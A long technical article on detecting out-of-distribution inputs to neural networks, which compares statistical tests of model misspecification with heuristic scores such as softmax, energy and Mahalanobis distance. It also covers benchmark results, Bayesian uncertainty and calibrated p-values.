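# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs in deep learning through model misspecification

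## What misspecification is, and how it differs from an unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a model was trained on. A classifier has no built-in way to reject such an input. It divides a total probability of 1 among its classes and returns the most probable class for any input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it returned a digit with a predicted probability of 91%.

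Model misspecification is an older idea from statistics. A model is misspecified when no values of its parameters make its assumptions hold for the data. Statisticians have had general tests for this since the early 1980s, and some machine learning researchers have proposed applying such tests to deep networks. They reason that the model's assumptions should fail for an input unlike the training data. This is sometimes true, but misspecification and unfamiliarity are separate ideas, and a detector built for one can be useless for the other.

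### What a model class is, and what fitting finds

A model class is the set of probability distributions, or prediction functions, that a model can represent as its parameters vary. A straight line has two parameters, an intercept and a slope, while a neural network's parameters are its weights. Golden, Henley and colleagues (2016), in *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification*, write the class as a collection of densities $f(x;\theta)$, one for each parameter setting $\theta$. Let $p$ be the density that generated the data. The class is well-specified if some $\theta^*$ gives $f(x;\theta^*)=p(x)$, and misspecified if no setting does.

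The same definition applies to prediction, where the class consists of conditional distributions $f(y\mid x;\theta)$ of a label $y$ given an input $x$. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) call this class well-specified when one member equals the true $p(y\mid x)$. Such a model makes an assumption about how the label depends on the input, but none about how the inputs are distributed.

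Maximum likelihood is the standard way to pick a member of the class. It chooses the parameters under which the observed data are most probable, or equivalently those that minimise the average negative log-likelihood

$$\ell_n(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log f(x_i;\theta).$$

Training a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss is maximum likelihood, and so is fitting a line by least squares if the noise is Gaussian with a fixed spread. As the data grow, the average approaches an expectation under the true density, which splits in two:

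$$-\mathbb{E}_p\left[\log f(x;\theta)\right]=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,f_\theta),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,f_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_p\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{f(x;\theta)}\right].$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the data are and does not depend on $\theta$. The other term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two densities agree and positive otherwise. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the divergence. In a well-specified class the minimum is zero and the fit converges, under suitable conditions, to the true parameter. A misspecified class has no true parameter, so the fit converges to the parameter that minimises the divergence, which statisticians call the pseudo-true parameter. Halbert White's "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models" (Econometrica, 1982) gives the asymptotic theory. Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the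 subject, describes the result as convergence to "the best approximation to the truth".

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that likelihood is advisable even for misspecified models, since it still finds the best member available. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) agrees that the fit has a definite target but cautions that this may not be the quantity the analyst wanted. Detecting misspecification is also difficult because $H(p)$ is unknown for real data, so we can estimate the divergence only up to an unknown constant. A loss of 2.1 might come from a perfect model of noisy data or from a poor model of clean data. We can use the loss to rank two models, but we can't tell from the loss alone that both are wrong, so a test for misspecification needs other evidence.

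"Misspecification" has another meaning in AI safety. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), for instance, uses it for cases where designers wrongly specify what they want a system to do. The statistical sense concerns only how well a class of distributions fits the data.

### What makes an input out-of-distribution

An OOD input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The standard survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), separates two kinds of change, covariate shift and semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while the labels stay the same. Most definitions add that $p(y\mid x)$, the relation between input and label, stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision system trained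 on daytime pictures and used at night. Under semantic shift, classes absent from training appear, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls "novel classes". This happens, for example, when someone shows a frog to a network trained only on cats and dogs.

Researchers don't agree on which inputs count as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) follows a common benchmark convention that counts only semantic shift as OOD. Covariate-shifted inputs count as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle them. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) treats anything dissimilar to the training set as OOD, including a dog breed missing from the training photographs. Flagging an unfamiliar breed is therefore a correct detection under the lecture notes' definition but a false alarm under the benchmark convention.

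Even within one convention, the border between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs can be vague. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested a network on increasingly brightened versions of the test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness increased. No step is obviously the one where the images leave the original distribution.

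### A line that is right and a line that is wrong

A straight-line example shows that misspecification and unfamiliarity are independent. Suppose the training inputs $x$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with enough observations to make chance error in the fit negligible. If the labels follow $y=1+2x$ plus noise, the class of straight lines is well-specified. If they follow $y=x^2$ plus noise, no straight line fits the true relationship, so the class is misspecified. Least squares then gives $y=x-\tfrac16$, the pseudo-true line.

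| | Familiar input, $x=0.5$ | Unfamiliar input, $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Well-specified: truth is $1+2x$ | Predicts 2; truth is 2 | Predicts 7; truth is 7 |
| Misspecified: truth is $x^2$ | Predicts 0.33; truth is 0.25 | Predicts 2.83; truth is 9 |

The top right cell is an OOD input for which the model and its prediction are both correct. The bottom left cell is a misspecified model on an ordinary input. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should flag the cases in the right-hand column, and a detector of misspecification should flag those in the bottom row.

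With limited data, predictions in the top right cell are less reliable, because small errors in the slope grow with distance from the training inputs. Ge and colleagues prove that when the class is well specified, maximum likelihood's extra loss on the new distribution shrinks in proportion to $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})/n$, up to constants and a logarithm, where $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices (explained below) for the training and new inputs. For a line trained on inputs from 0 to 1, the trace is 2 if the new inputs come from the same range and 50 if they lie between 2 and 3. Extrapolating therefore increases the extra loss by a factor of 25, but more training data still drives it to zero. They also prove that no other method improves on maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Plain maximum likelihood loses this guarantee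 when the class is misspecified.

### What links the two

The bottom right cell shows how the two are linked. Between 0 and 1, the wrong line is never off by more than 0.17. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, that error is hard to see and harmless for most purposes. At $x=3$, the same line is off by more than 6. A model can be adequate for the training distribution but inadequate for the one it is used on, and moving to new inputs exposes the fault. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes the same problem in medical prediction, where a model that isn't flexible enough may fit well only in some regions of the inputs.

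The best-fitting line also depends on where the training inputs lie. If they had been between 2 and 3, least squares would have given roughly $y=5x-6.17$, which predicts 8.83 at $x=3$ and is nearly right. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that when a class is misspecified, the member closest to the truth for the training distribution can differ drastically from the best one for the test distribution. A well-specified class contains the truth, which is the best choice for both distributions.

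Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show how much a change in the input distribution can increase the error of a misspecified model. They assume that some function in the class stays within $\varepsilon$ of the truth at every input, and that no input is more than $C$ times as probable in use as in training. Least squares can then have a squared error of about $C\varepsilon^2$ on the new distribution, even with unlimited data. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $C=100$ that is 0.25, against at most 0.0025 for the good function in the same class. In their example, one function has a small error everywhere, while another is perfect almost everywhere but badly wrong in a region that is rare in training. The second function can have the lower average training error, and the new distribution then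 concentrates on the region where it is wrong. They also give a fitting rule that compares functions only where their predictions differ considerably, and its error bound does not grow with $C$, so part of the error under least squares comes from the fitting method rather than the function class.

Whether this carries over to deep networks is debatable. Ge and colleagues suggest that large models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, questions whether expressiveness is enough. Even if a model class contains all Turing machines, finite data limits the learner to those with short enough descriptions, and describing nature may take a longer one. A large network's class may also contain the truth along with many other functions that fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere, which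 is called underspecification. The class is then well-specified by the strict definition, but the trained network can still fail on new inputs. Anyone who applies a misspecification measure to a deep network therefore has to decide whether to test if any weights could be right or if the trained weights are right for the input in question. In practice, the second question is usually the one that matters.

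### Three questions about one input

Three questions need to be kept apart. Is the input from a new distribution? Is the model wrong for it? Is this prediction wrong?

The answer to any of these questions can differ from the answers to the others. At $x=3$, the true line is a correct model even though the input comes from a new distribution. The wrong line crosses the parabola at about $x=0.21$ and $x=0.79$, so it predicts perfectly there by luck. A correct model also makes errors. If a classifier rightly gives a blurred picture a 70% chance of being a cat and answers "cat", it will be wrong on 30% of such pictures. A test of the model's assumptions should not flag those errors, since the model predicted their frequency.

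Hodge and colleagues make similar distinctions for a car's traffic-sign detector. A Chinese sign is outside the intended domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data has only a handful of images of it. If the network fails to learn a sign despite ample images, that is a model error. An engineer would restrict where the car drives in the first case, collect more images in the second, and retrain the network in the third. An alarm that doesn't distinguish these cases therefore loses useful information.

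Guérin and colleagues tested how well a classifier's errors can be caught by knowing only which inputs are unfamiliar. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by labeling each image correctly as familiar or unfamiliar, then measured the share of the classifier's errors it caught across 27 OOD data sets and two network architectures. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, the median share was below 93%, and the missed errors were familiar images that the network got wrong. When the images were altered by an attacker or by changes such as blur and brightness, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions. The exact percentages depend on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images in the test, but a better OOD detector would not help, because the simulated one already identified every unfamiliar image correctly.

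They conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. That is sensible when only the errors matter, but less so for someone who wants to know why a system is failing or whether to keep using it. It also requires labelled examples of the conditions in which failures will occur. Many common OOD scores don't directly answer any of the three questions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that they instead indicate whether a network's internal features are atypical or its prediction is unconfident.

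### A batch of data and a single input

Classical tests of misspecification use a batch of observations. The theory in Golden and colleagues concerns $n$ independent observations, and its guarantees hold as $n$ grows. An OOD detector usually has to judge one input at a time, which is much harder because nearly any single point could have come from several distributions. If one label lies far from the fitted line, the line may be wrong or the noise may have been large for that label, but if a hundred labels all lie above the line, the line is almost certainly wrong.

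The other difficulty is that detecting misspecification can require labels. The wrong line mispredicts $y$, so we can detect its error only by observing $y$, and the correct labels are seldom available once a classifier is deployed. A density model needs no labels because it assigns a probability density to the input itself. However, it tests assumptions about images or text in general, which may have little to do with the prediction we want.

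### The quantities that the tests use

Most of the measures start from three derivatives-based objects. The log-likelihood gradient is the direction in which a small change of the parameters would most increase the log-probability of an observation:

$$g(x;\theta)=\nabla_\theta\log f(x;\theta).$$

At the fitted parameters the gradients of the training data average to zero, because otherwise a better fit would be available. If the gradients on new data average to something clearly different from zero, those data are pulling the parameters elsewhere. The Fisher information describes how large and how variable such gradients should be if the model is true:

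$$\mathcal{I}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim f_\theta}\left[g(x;\theta)\,g(x;\theta)^{\top}\right].$$

It gives a gradient its scale, since a pull that is alarming for one parameter may be routine for another. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss,

$$H(\theta)=\nabla_\theta^2\,\ell_n(\theta),$$

and it describes how sharply the loss curves as the parameters move away from the fit. In a well-specified model the Hessian and the Fisher information agree on average at the true parameter, an equality on which the information matrix test builds.

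For the straight line one can write all this out. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ and residual $r=y-a-bx$, the gradient for the intercept and slope is $(r/\sigma^2)(1,x)$, and each input contributes

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix}1&x\\x&x^2\end{pmatrix}$$

to both the Fisher information and the Hessian. This matrix depends on $x$ alone. It changes when an unfamiliar input arrives, with no label needed, and it is the same whether the line is right or wrong. The residual, which carries the evidence of a wrong line, enters only through the gradient. So in this simple case a measure that needs no labels detects unfamiliarity and is blind to misspecification.

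The practical obstacle in deep learning is the size of the two matrices. Each has one row and one column per parameter, so for a network with a million weights, which is small by today's standards, each matrix has $10^{12}$ entries and takes up four terabytes at four bytes per entry. Every measure for large networks has to approximate the matrices or avoid using them.

A statistical test turns such quantities into a decision. It starts from a null hypothesis, here that the model is correct for the data, and computes a statistic that should be small if the hypothesis holds. The p-value is the probability, under that hypothesis, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. It is not the probability that the model is correct. Raising an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 0.05 gives a false alarm rate of 5%, if the p-value is calculated accurately. Power is the probability that the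 test raises an alarm when the model is wrong, and it depends on how wrong the model is and how much data there is. For the line fitted to a parabola on inputs from 0 to 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, a 5% test for curvature has a power of roughly 18% with 50 labelled observations and needs about 350 to reach 80%. The absence of an alarm on a small batch is therefore very weak evidence that the model is correct.

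Papers on OOD detection more often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each input a score, and the curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold on that score. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and used the entropy of its predicted probabilities to detect pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.97, but some of the clothing still received very low uncertainty.

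AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold, but it is an incomplete guide to using them in practice. Hodge and colleagues want safety requirements to state a false alarm rate at a given detection rate. It also matters how rare OOD inputs are. If 1% of inputs are OOD and a detector catches 90% of them with a 5% false alarm rate, only about 15% of its alarms will be correct.

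### How the idea entered AI safety

Most systems cannot detect when their underlying assumptions have failed and will "continue to predict and act" on inputs far outside their scope, according to the project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*. The project's leader, Percy Liang of Stanford, proposed training models to suit a whole family of possible test distributions and using methods based on statistical moments to learn the process behind the data. He also proposed testing during operation whether the assumptions of either approach had failed, with a fallback if they had. Liang's team was one of 37 that the institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, chose in 2015 to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research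 to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The recommended grant for his project was $255,160.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discussed the subject a year later in its treatment of robustness to distributional change. It groups approaches by how much they assume. Some assume a well-specified model, usually together with covariate shift. According to the paper, the covariate shift assumption cannot be tested when the new data have no labels, so a system that relies on it could fail silently. The paper also lists the difficulty of detecting misspecification among the main obstacles to these approaches.

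Other approaches use a partially specified model, which makes assumptions about some aspects of the distribution and leaves the rest open. In linear regression, for example, it is enough to assume that the noise averages to zero at every input. The noise can have any shape, and the correct coefficients remain the best ones when the inputs shift. A more ambitious version models only the errors. It uses a batch of unlabelled data from the new distribution to try to estimate how often the model is wrong there, under assumptions such as conditional independence between parts of the error. This could work even where accurate prediction is infeasible, because it would then only need to return a large error estimate.

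## Heuristic scores on classifiers, and the charge that they answer the wrong question

Any formal test of misspecification has to compete with scores that require almost no computation. The most common are heuristic scores on a trained classifier, which need no retraining and no examples of OOD inputs. People use them because they do well on benchmarks. The usual baselines are the maximum softmax probability, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance.

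### Three scores from one forward pass

A classifier's second-to-last layer turns an input $x$ into a vector of features, $\phi(x)$. The last layer combines the features into one number per class, the logits $f_1(x),\dots,f_C(x)$, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C}e^{f_k(x)}}.$$

The maximum softmax probability is the largest class probability the classifier outputs, and a low value suggests that the input is OOD. Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced the score knowing that softmax probabilities are unreliable as literal measures of confidence, but detection only requires them to be lower for OOD inputs than for familiar ones. With their CIFAR-10 network, the score separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. Subtler differences were harder to detect. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper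 text, the AUROC for separating newspaper text from weblogs was only 0.61.

The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), also uses the overall size of the logits:

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_{c=1}^{C}e^{f_c(x)/T}.$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, often set to 1, and a high energy suggests that the input is out-of-distribution. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so with two classes, the logits (10, 5) and (5, 0) both give a maximum probability of 0.993. Their energies, however, are about −10 and −5. In the paper's example, a CIFAR-10 image gets a maximum probability of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a picture of a house number gets 0.99 and −7.11.

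Whether this extra information helps depends on the network. Let $f_{\max}$ be the largest logit and $\delta=\log\sum_c e^{f_c-f_{\max}}$, which grows as other logits approach the largest. At $T=1$, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability is $-\delta$, while the negative energy is $f_{\max}+\delta$. A second logit close to the largest therefore makes an input look more out-of-distribution under the softmax score and slightly less so under the energy score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared both scores with $f_{\max}$ alone on three networks, and each of the three scores performed best on one network.

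The Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead of the logits:

$$d(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of training class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features around their class averages, pooled over all classes. A deviation counts more in directions where the training features barely vary. Unlike the other two, this score is based on an explicit model of the features. If the features of every class followed a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, then $-d(x)/2$ would be the log-density under the nearest class, up to a constant.

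All three scores need one ordinary forward pass. The Mahalanobis distance also needs the class averages and one stored covariance matrix, which for 1,024 features has about a million entries and takes four megabytes. This matrix is far smaller than the Fisher information because it has one row per feature instead of one per parameter. Computing the distance at many layers, as the original 2018 proposal did, is slower. In *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) found that it took 2.3 times as long as a forward pass of a small network, excluding an input-adjustment step that needs another backward and forward pass.

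### How the scores rank

Comparisons often report the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. The literature calls this share FPR95, but "miss rate" is clearer, because these are the OOD inputs the detector misses at a false alarm rate of 5%. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, measured it for 44 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and averaged the results over five OOD data sets. The table gives the average across the classifiers and the results for four of them, in percent.

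| Network | Maximum softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalised features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 95.9 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0 | 47.3 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| SwinV2-B | 43.4 | 35.5 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" training | 46.5 | 33.7 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| Average of all 44 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

The networks in the first two rows share an architecture but were trained differently. The Mahalanobis distance is the best of the four scores on the first and misses nearly all out-of-distribution inputs on the second. Müller and Hein trace such failures to the assumption that features are Gaussian, so the score's own model is misspecified. If the features were Gaussian, the vectors in each class would have very similar lengths. In the SwinV2 network the lengths vary widely, and images with short feature vectors get small distances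 whatever they show, so even a plain black image can look in-distribution. Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 before computing the averages and the covariance fixes much of this. For a SwinV2 network, it cut the number of failures on 17 simple synthetic test sets from 10 to 0.

Other evaluations rank the scores differently. In *Mining the Shadows* (2026), the maximum softmax probability has an average AUROC of 0.862 over three image data sets, compared with 0.779 for the plain Mahalanobis distance. The two scores perform almost equally on CIFAR-10 but differ widely on a 200-class version of ImageNet, where their AUROCs are 0.901 and 0.747 respectively. *CORE* (2026) finds that logit-based scores are the most consistent across architectures.

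Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores, including one based on the size of a gradient, and found that none was best overall. On convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit did best when the new classes were close to the training classes, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the new images became more distant. The plain Mahalanobis distance was rarely among the best scores. On ImageNet, it ranked first in 6% of cases, compared with 34% for the normalised version.

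Even the best detectors can miss most of the out-of-distribution images in a hard test. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 mislabelled images from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside its 1,000 classes, such as a small aquarium fish labelled as an electric ray. They ran 21 detectors on eight supervised networks. A normalised form of the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest miss rate on six of the eight, but the best combination of detector and network still missed 64.4% of the images. The best detector for one of these networks missed 16.9% of the images in NINCO, an earlier hand-checked benchmark, but 65.0% of the new ones.

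### What the features and logits leave out

Better scoring rules may not be able to close this gap. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argue that training a classifier only on familiar classes does not require it to learn what sets those classes apart from everything else. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, while logit-based scores measure how uncertain the network is about which label to assign. Neither establishes whether the input comes from a new distribution. They call such detectors "misspecified" in the sense that the score does not match the task, rather than in the statistical sense.

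Their simplest example is a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which reached 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, because training had not required the network to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. A formal measure computed from the same features would also fail, because inputs with identical features get identical values. To detect the dogs, the measure would have to use earlier layers, where the difference may still be present.

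To see how far this affects larger networks, Li and colleagues built an oracle, a linear classifier trained on labelled features of both ImageNet and OOD images, which a real detector would not have. They tested it on held-out images using four ImageNet models (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, the last two being vision transformers), and even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder OOD images. They call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Still, the shortfall shrinks slowly with scale. It remained above 5% for a much larger vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data when the OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, a set of classes close to ImageNet's.

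Much of the remaining error came from features that were irrelevant to distinguishing in-distribution from OOD inputs. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the in-distribution and OOD features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, and for the two vision transformers it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

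However, choosing the directions requires OOD examples, and directions that work well for one kind of OOD image can work badly for another. With ViT-S/16, the 32 directions found using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but made detection of textures and wildlife photographs considerably worse. When a detector is fitted only to familiar data, there is no way to tell which directions will matter.

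A more accurate model of the familiar features doesn't reliably improve detection either. As Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, the Gaussian model fitted the training distribution less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Müller and Hein's normalisation, by contrast, improved both the fit and the detection. A misspecification measure of how well a model fits familiar data may therefore reveal little about how well that model detects unfamiliar data.

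Logit-based scores have a further problem, because a familiar input can have an ambiguous label. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the networks are unsure how to label them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. Networks can also make confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Pictures of striped textures had scores nearly indistinguishable from those of familiar images.

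They found the same in text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of examples from SNLI, a similar data set built from image captions, at the usual threshold. This is less of a failure for an alarm meant to catch wrong predictions, because SNLI has the same three labels as the training task and the model may well answer correctly.

The usual remedies did not solve the problem in their experiments. Adding a logit-based score to the Mahalanobis distance helped on only some data sets. Training a network to be uncertain about a chosen set of outliers improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. They also trained a classifier of keyboards and porcupines with an extra "unseen" class, using cups and skyscrapers as its examples. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble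 cups, but failed for hamsters and mice.

### Why Bayesian uncertainty shrinks with more data

A Bayesian network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, instead of a single setting. Its uncertainty about a label then splits into two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]+I(y;\theta).$$

The term $\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[H]$ is the average noise in the label. The mutual information $I(y;\theta)$ is the epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much plausible settings of the weights disagree about $x$. This disagreement tends to grow away from the training data, so many researchers consider it the principled score for OOD detection.

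Li and colleagues object that the posterior concentrates on one setting of the weights as the training data grow. With unlimited data, the disagreement between settings would vanish for every input, including unfamiliar ones. They tested this with a Bayesian last layer on a ResNet-18's features, trained to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network with a single setting.

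A straight line fitted to inputs between 0 and 1 behaves the same way. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, uncertainty about the intercept and slope gives the prediction at $x=3$ a standard deviation of about 0.62 with 50 observations and 0.06 with 5,000. If the true function is the parabola, the line's error at $x=3$ stays large as this standard deviation shrinks, because the standard deviation leaves out the error from using the wrong model class.

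The line example also shows a limit to the objection. The variance at $x=3$ is 76 times that at $x=0.5$ for any amount of data, so ranking inputs by the epistemic term alone would still mark the unfamiliar one as more suspicious. But as data accumulates, that term shrinks while the label noise stays the same size, so the noise eventually dominates a classifier's total uncertainty. The objection is therefore strongest against detectors that use total uncertainty or a fixed threshold.

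### A trained class labelled as unfamiliar

Some apparent failures come from the benchmark instead of the detector. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector on a set of scanned documents and got an AUROC of 0.326. This is far below chance, so the detector was systematically ranking the supposedly unfamiliar documents as more familiar than the in-distribution inputs. The documents were memos, and both the network's training data and the data used to fit the detector included memos.

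Before the memos were deleted, the benchmark scored right answers as mistakes. Deleting them and retraining the network raised the AUROC to 0.911. On the same class, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

This is a reason to distrust dramatic failures on classes that closely resemble the training data, but it doesn't answer most of the critique by Li and colleagues. Balachandran developed a check for such leaks and ran it on 24 standard benchmark pairs. It flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which he attributes to the real difficulty of that pair. A gap also remained after the correction. Across 19 clean settings, a linear classifier with access to the OOD labels could use the detector's signals to separate OOD from in-distribution inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, while no detector without the labels came close. The signals in those settings therefore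 contained the necessary information, but it was hard to find without OOD examples.

Contamination also occurs in the opposite direction, when OOD test images contain objects from the trained classes. A detector that correctly accepts such an image is then marked as having missed an OOD input. Rozumnyi and colleagues pooled cleaned samples from 11 older OOD sets and found a miss rate of 12.2% for the best detector on a strong network. On the full, uncleaned sets, the best miss rates ranged from 1.2% to 48.2%. Absolute miss rates from older benchmarks therefore need some caution, even where the ranking of the detectors is right.

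### Turning a score into a p-value

A heuristic score comes without a threshold, and most papers choose one by looking at in-distribution test data. Haroush and colleagues make this step rigorous by treating detection as a hypothesis test. Let $T(x)$ be any score that is larger for more suspicious inputs, and compute it for $n$ in-distribution examples that played no part in training. In its simplest form, the p-value of a new input is

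$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:T(x_i)\ge T(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

If 19 of 999 held-out images score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 0.02. When the new image comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, every rank among them is equally likely, so an alarm at $p\le 0.05$ has a false alarm rate of at most 5%. This guarantee holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but it requires held-out images that were not used in training, because a network's responses to its training images are not representative of its responses to new ones. Haroush and colleagues broke this condition in their main comparison to match earlier work, and report that a version that met it gave much the same results.

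They distinguish two null hypotheses. The first is that the image comes from one of the training classes. To test it, they compute a p-value for every class and raise an alarm only if the largest is below the threshold. The second is that the image comes from the class the network predicted. Testing this takes only one p-value, but the network's mistakes can cause extra alarms. With a nominal rate of 5% and an accuracy of 95%, the bound on the false alarm rate rises to 9.75%. An alarm also becomes ambiguous, since the image may be unfamiliar or simply misclassified.

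Their own detector computes p-values from the largest activation in each channel of every layer and combines them. On a benchmark of small images, it detected an average of 96.4% of OOD inputs at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 86.1% for the many-layer Mahalanobis distance and 46.7% for the maximum softmax probability. The extra computation took slightly less time than the forward pass.

The best version restricted to a single late layer caught only 64.7%. Earlier layers evidently contain information that the final features lack, which weakens the conclusion drawn from the dogs and cats. However, the benchmark's OOD images were fairly unlike the training images (house numbers versus animals and vehicles, for example), and Haroush and colleagues expect early layers to help less when the two are similar.

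A heuristic score can have a valid p-value without measuring misspecification. The p-value is valid for any $T$, even a random number, which at the 5% level would give a 5% false alarm rate and 5% power. The null hypothesis concerns only where the input came from and does not involve the classifier's assumptions. For the straight line, the distance of $x$ from the middle of the training range gives a valid p-value that is the same whether the line is right or wrong.

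The choice of $T$ determines what the test can detect, and Haroush and colleagues point out that no choice is the most powerful against every possible OOD distribution. A formal misspecification measure can serve as $T$. Calibrating it on held-out data would control false alarms without relying on large-sample theory, which is often doubtful for deep networks.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

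Guérin and colleagues propose dropping the question of where an input came from. They define the scope of a classifier $f$ as the set of inputs it gets right,

$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x: f(x)=\Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct label, and a perfect monitor rejects every input outside that set and no others. This avoids arguments about how bright an image must be before it counts as OOD. It also makes the target depend on the network, as it should, since two networks trained on the same data make different mistakes.

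Besides simulating a perfect OOD detector, they tested six real monitors, including the maximum softmax probability, energy and the Mahalanobis distance. They paired each of three training sets with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with altered images and three with adversarial attacks. With two network architectures, this gave 54 scenarios. They scored every monitor on both separating OOD from in-distribution inputs and catching wrong predictions, and compared the monitors in pairs with a statistical test.

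The two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that draws boxes around the training features and rejects anything outside them, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD inputs. Someone choosing a monitor from OOD results alone could therefore pick the wrong one. One weakness is that most monitors used the threshold that worked best on the test data, which an operator could not know in advance.

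By the same reasoning, training images that the network gets wrong are poor examples of safe inputs for fitting a monitor, even though they are in-distribution by definition. When Guérin and colleagues left them out, the share of errors caught by a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision.

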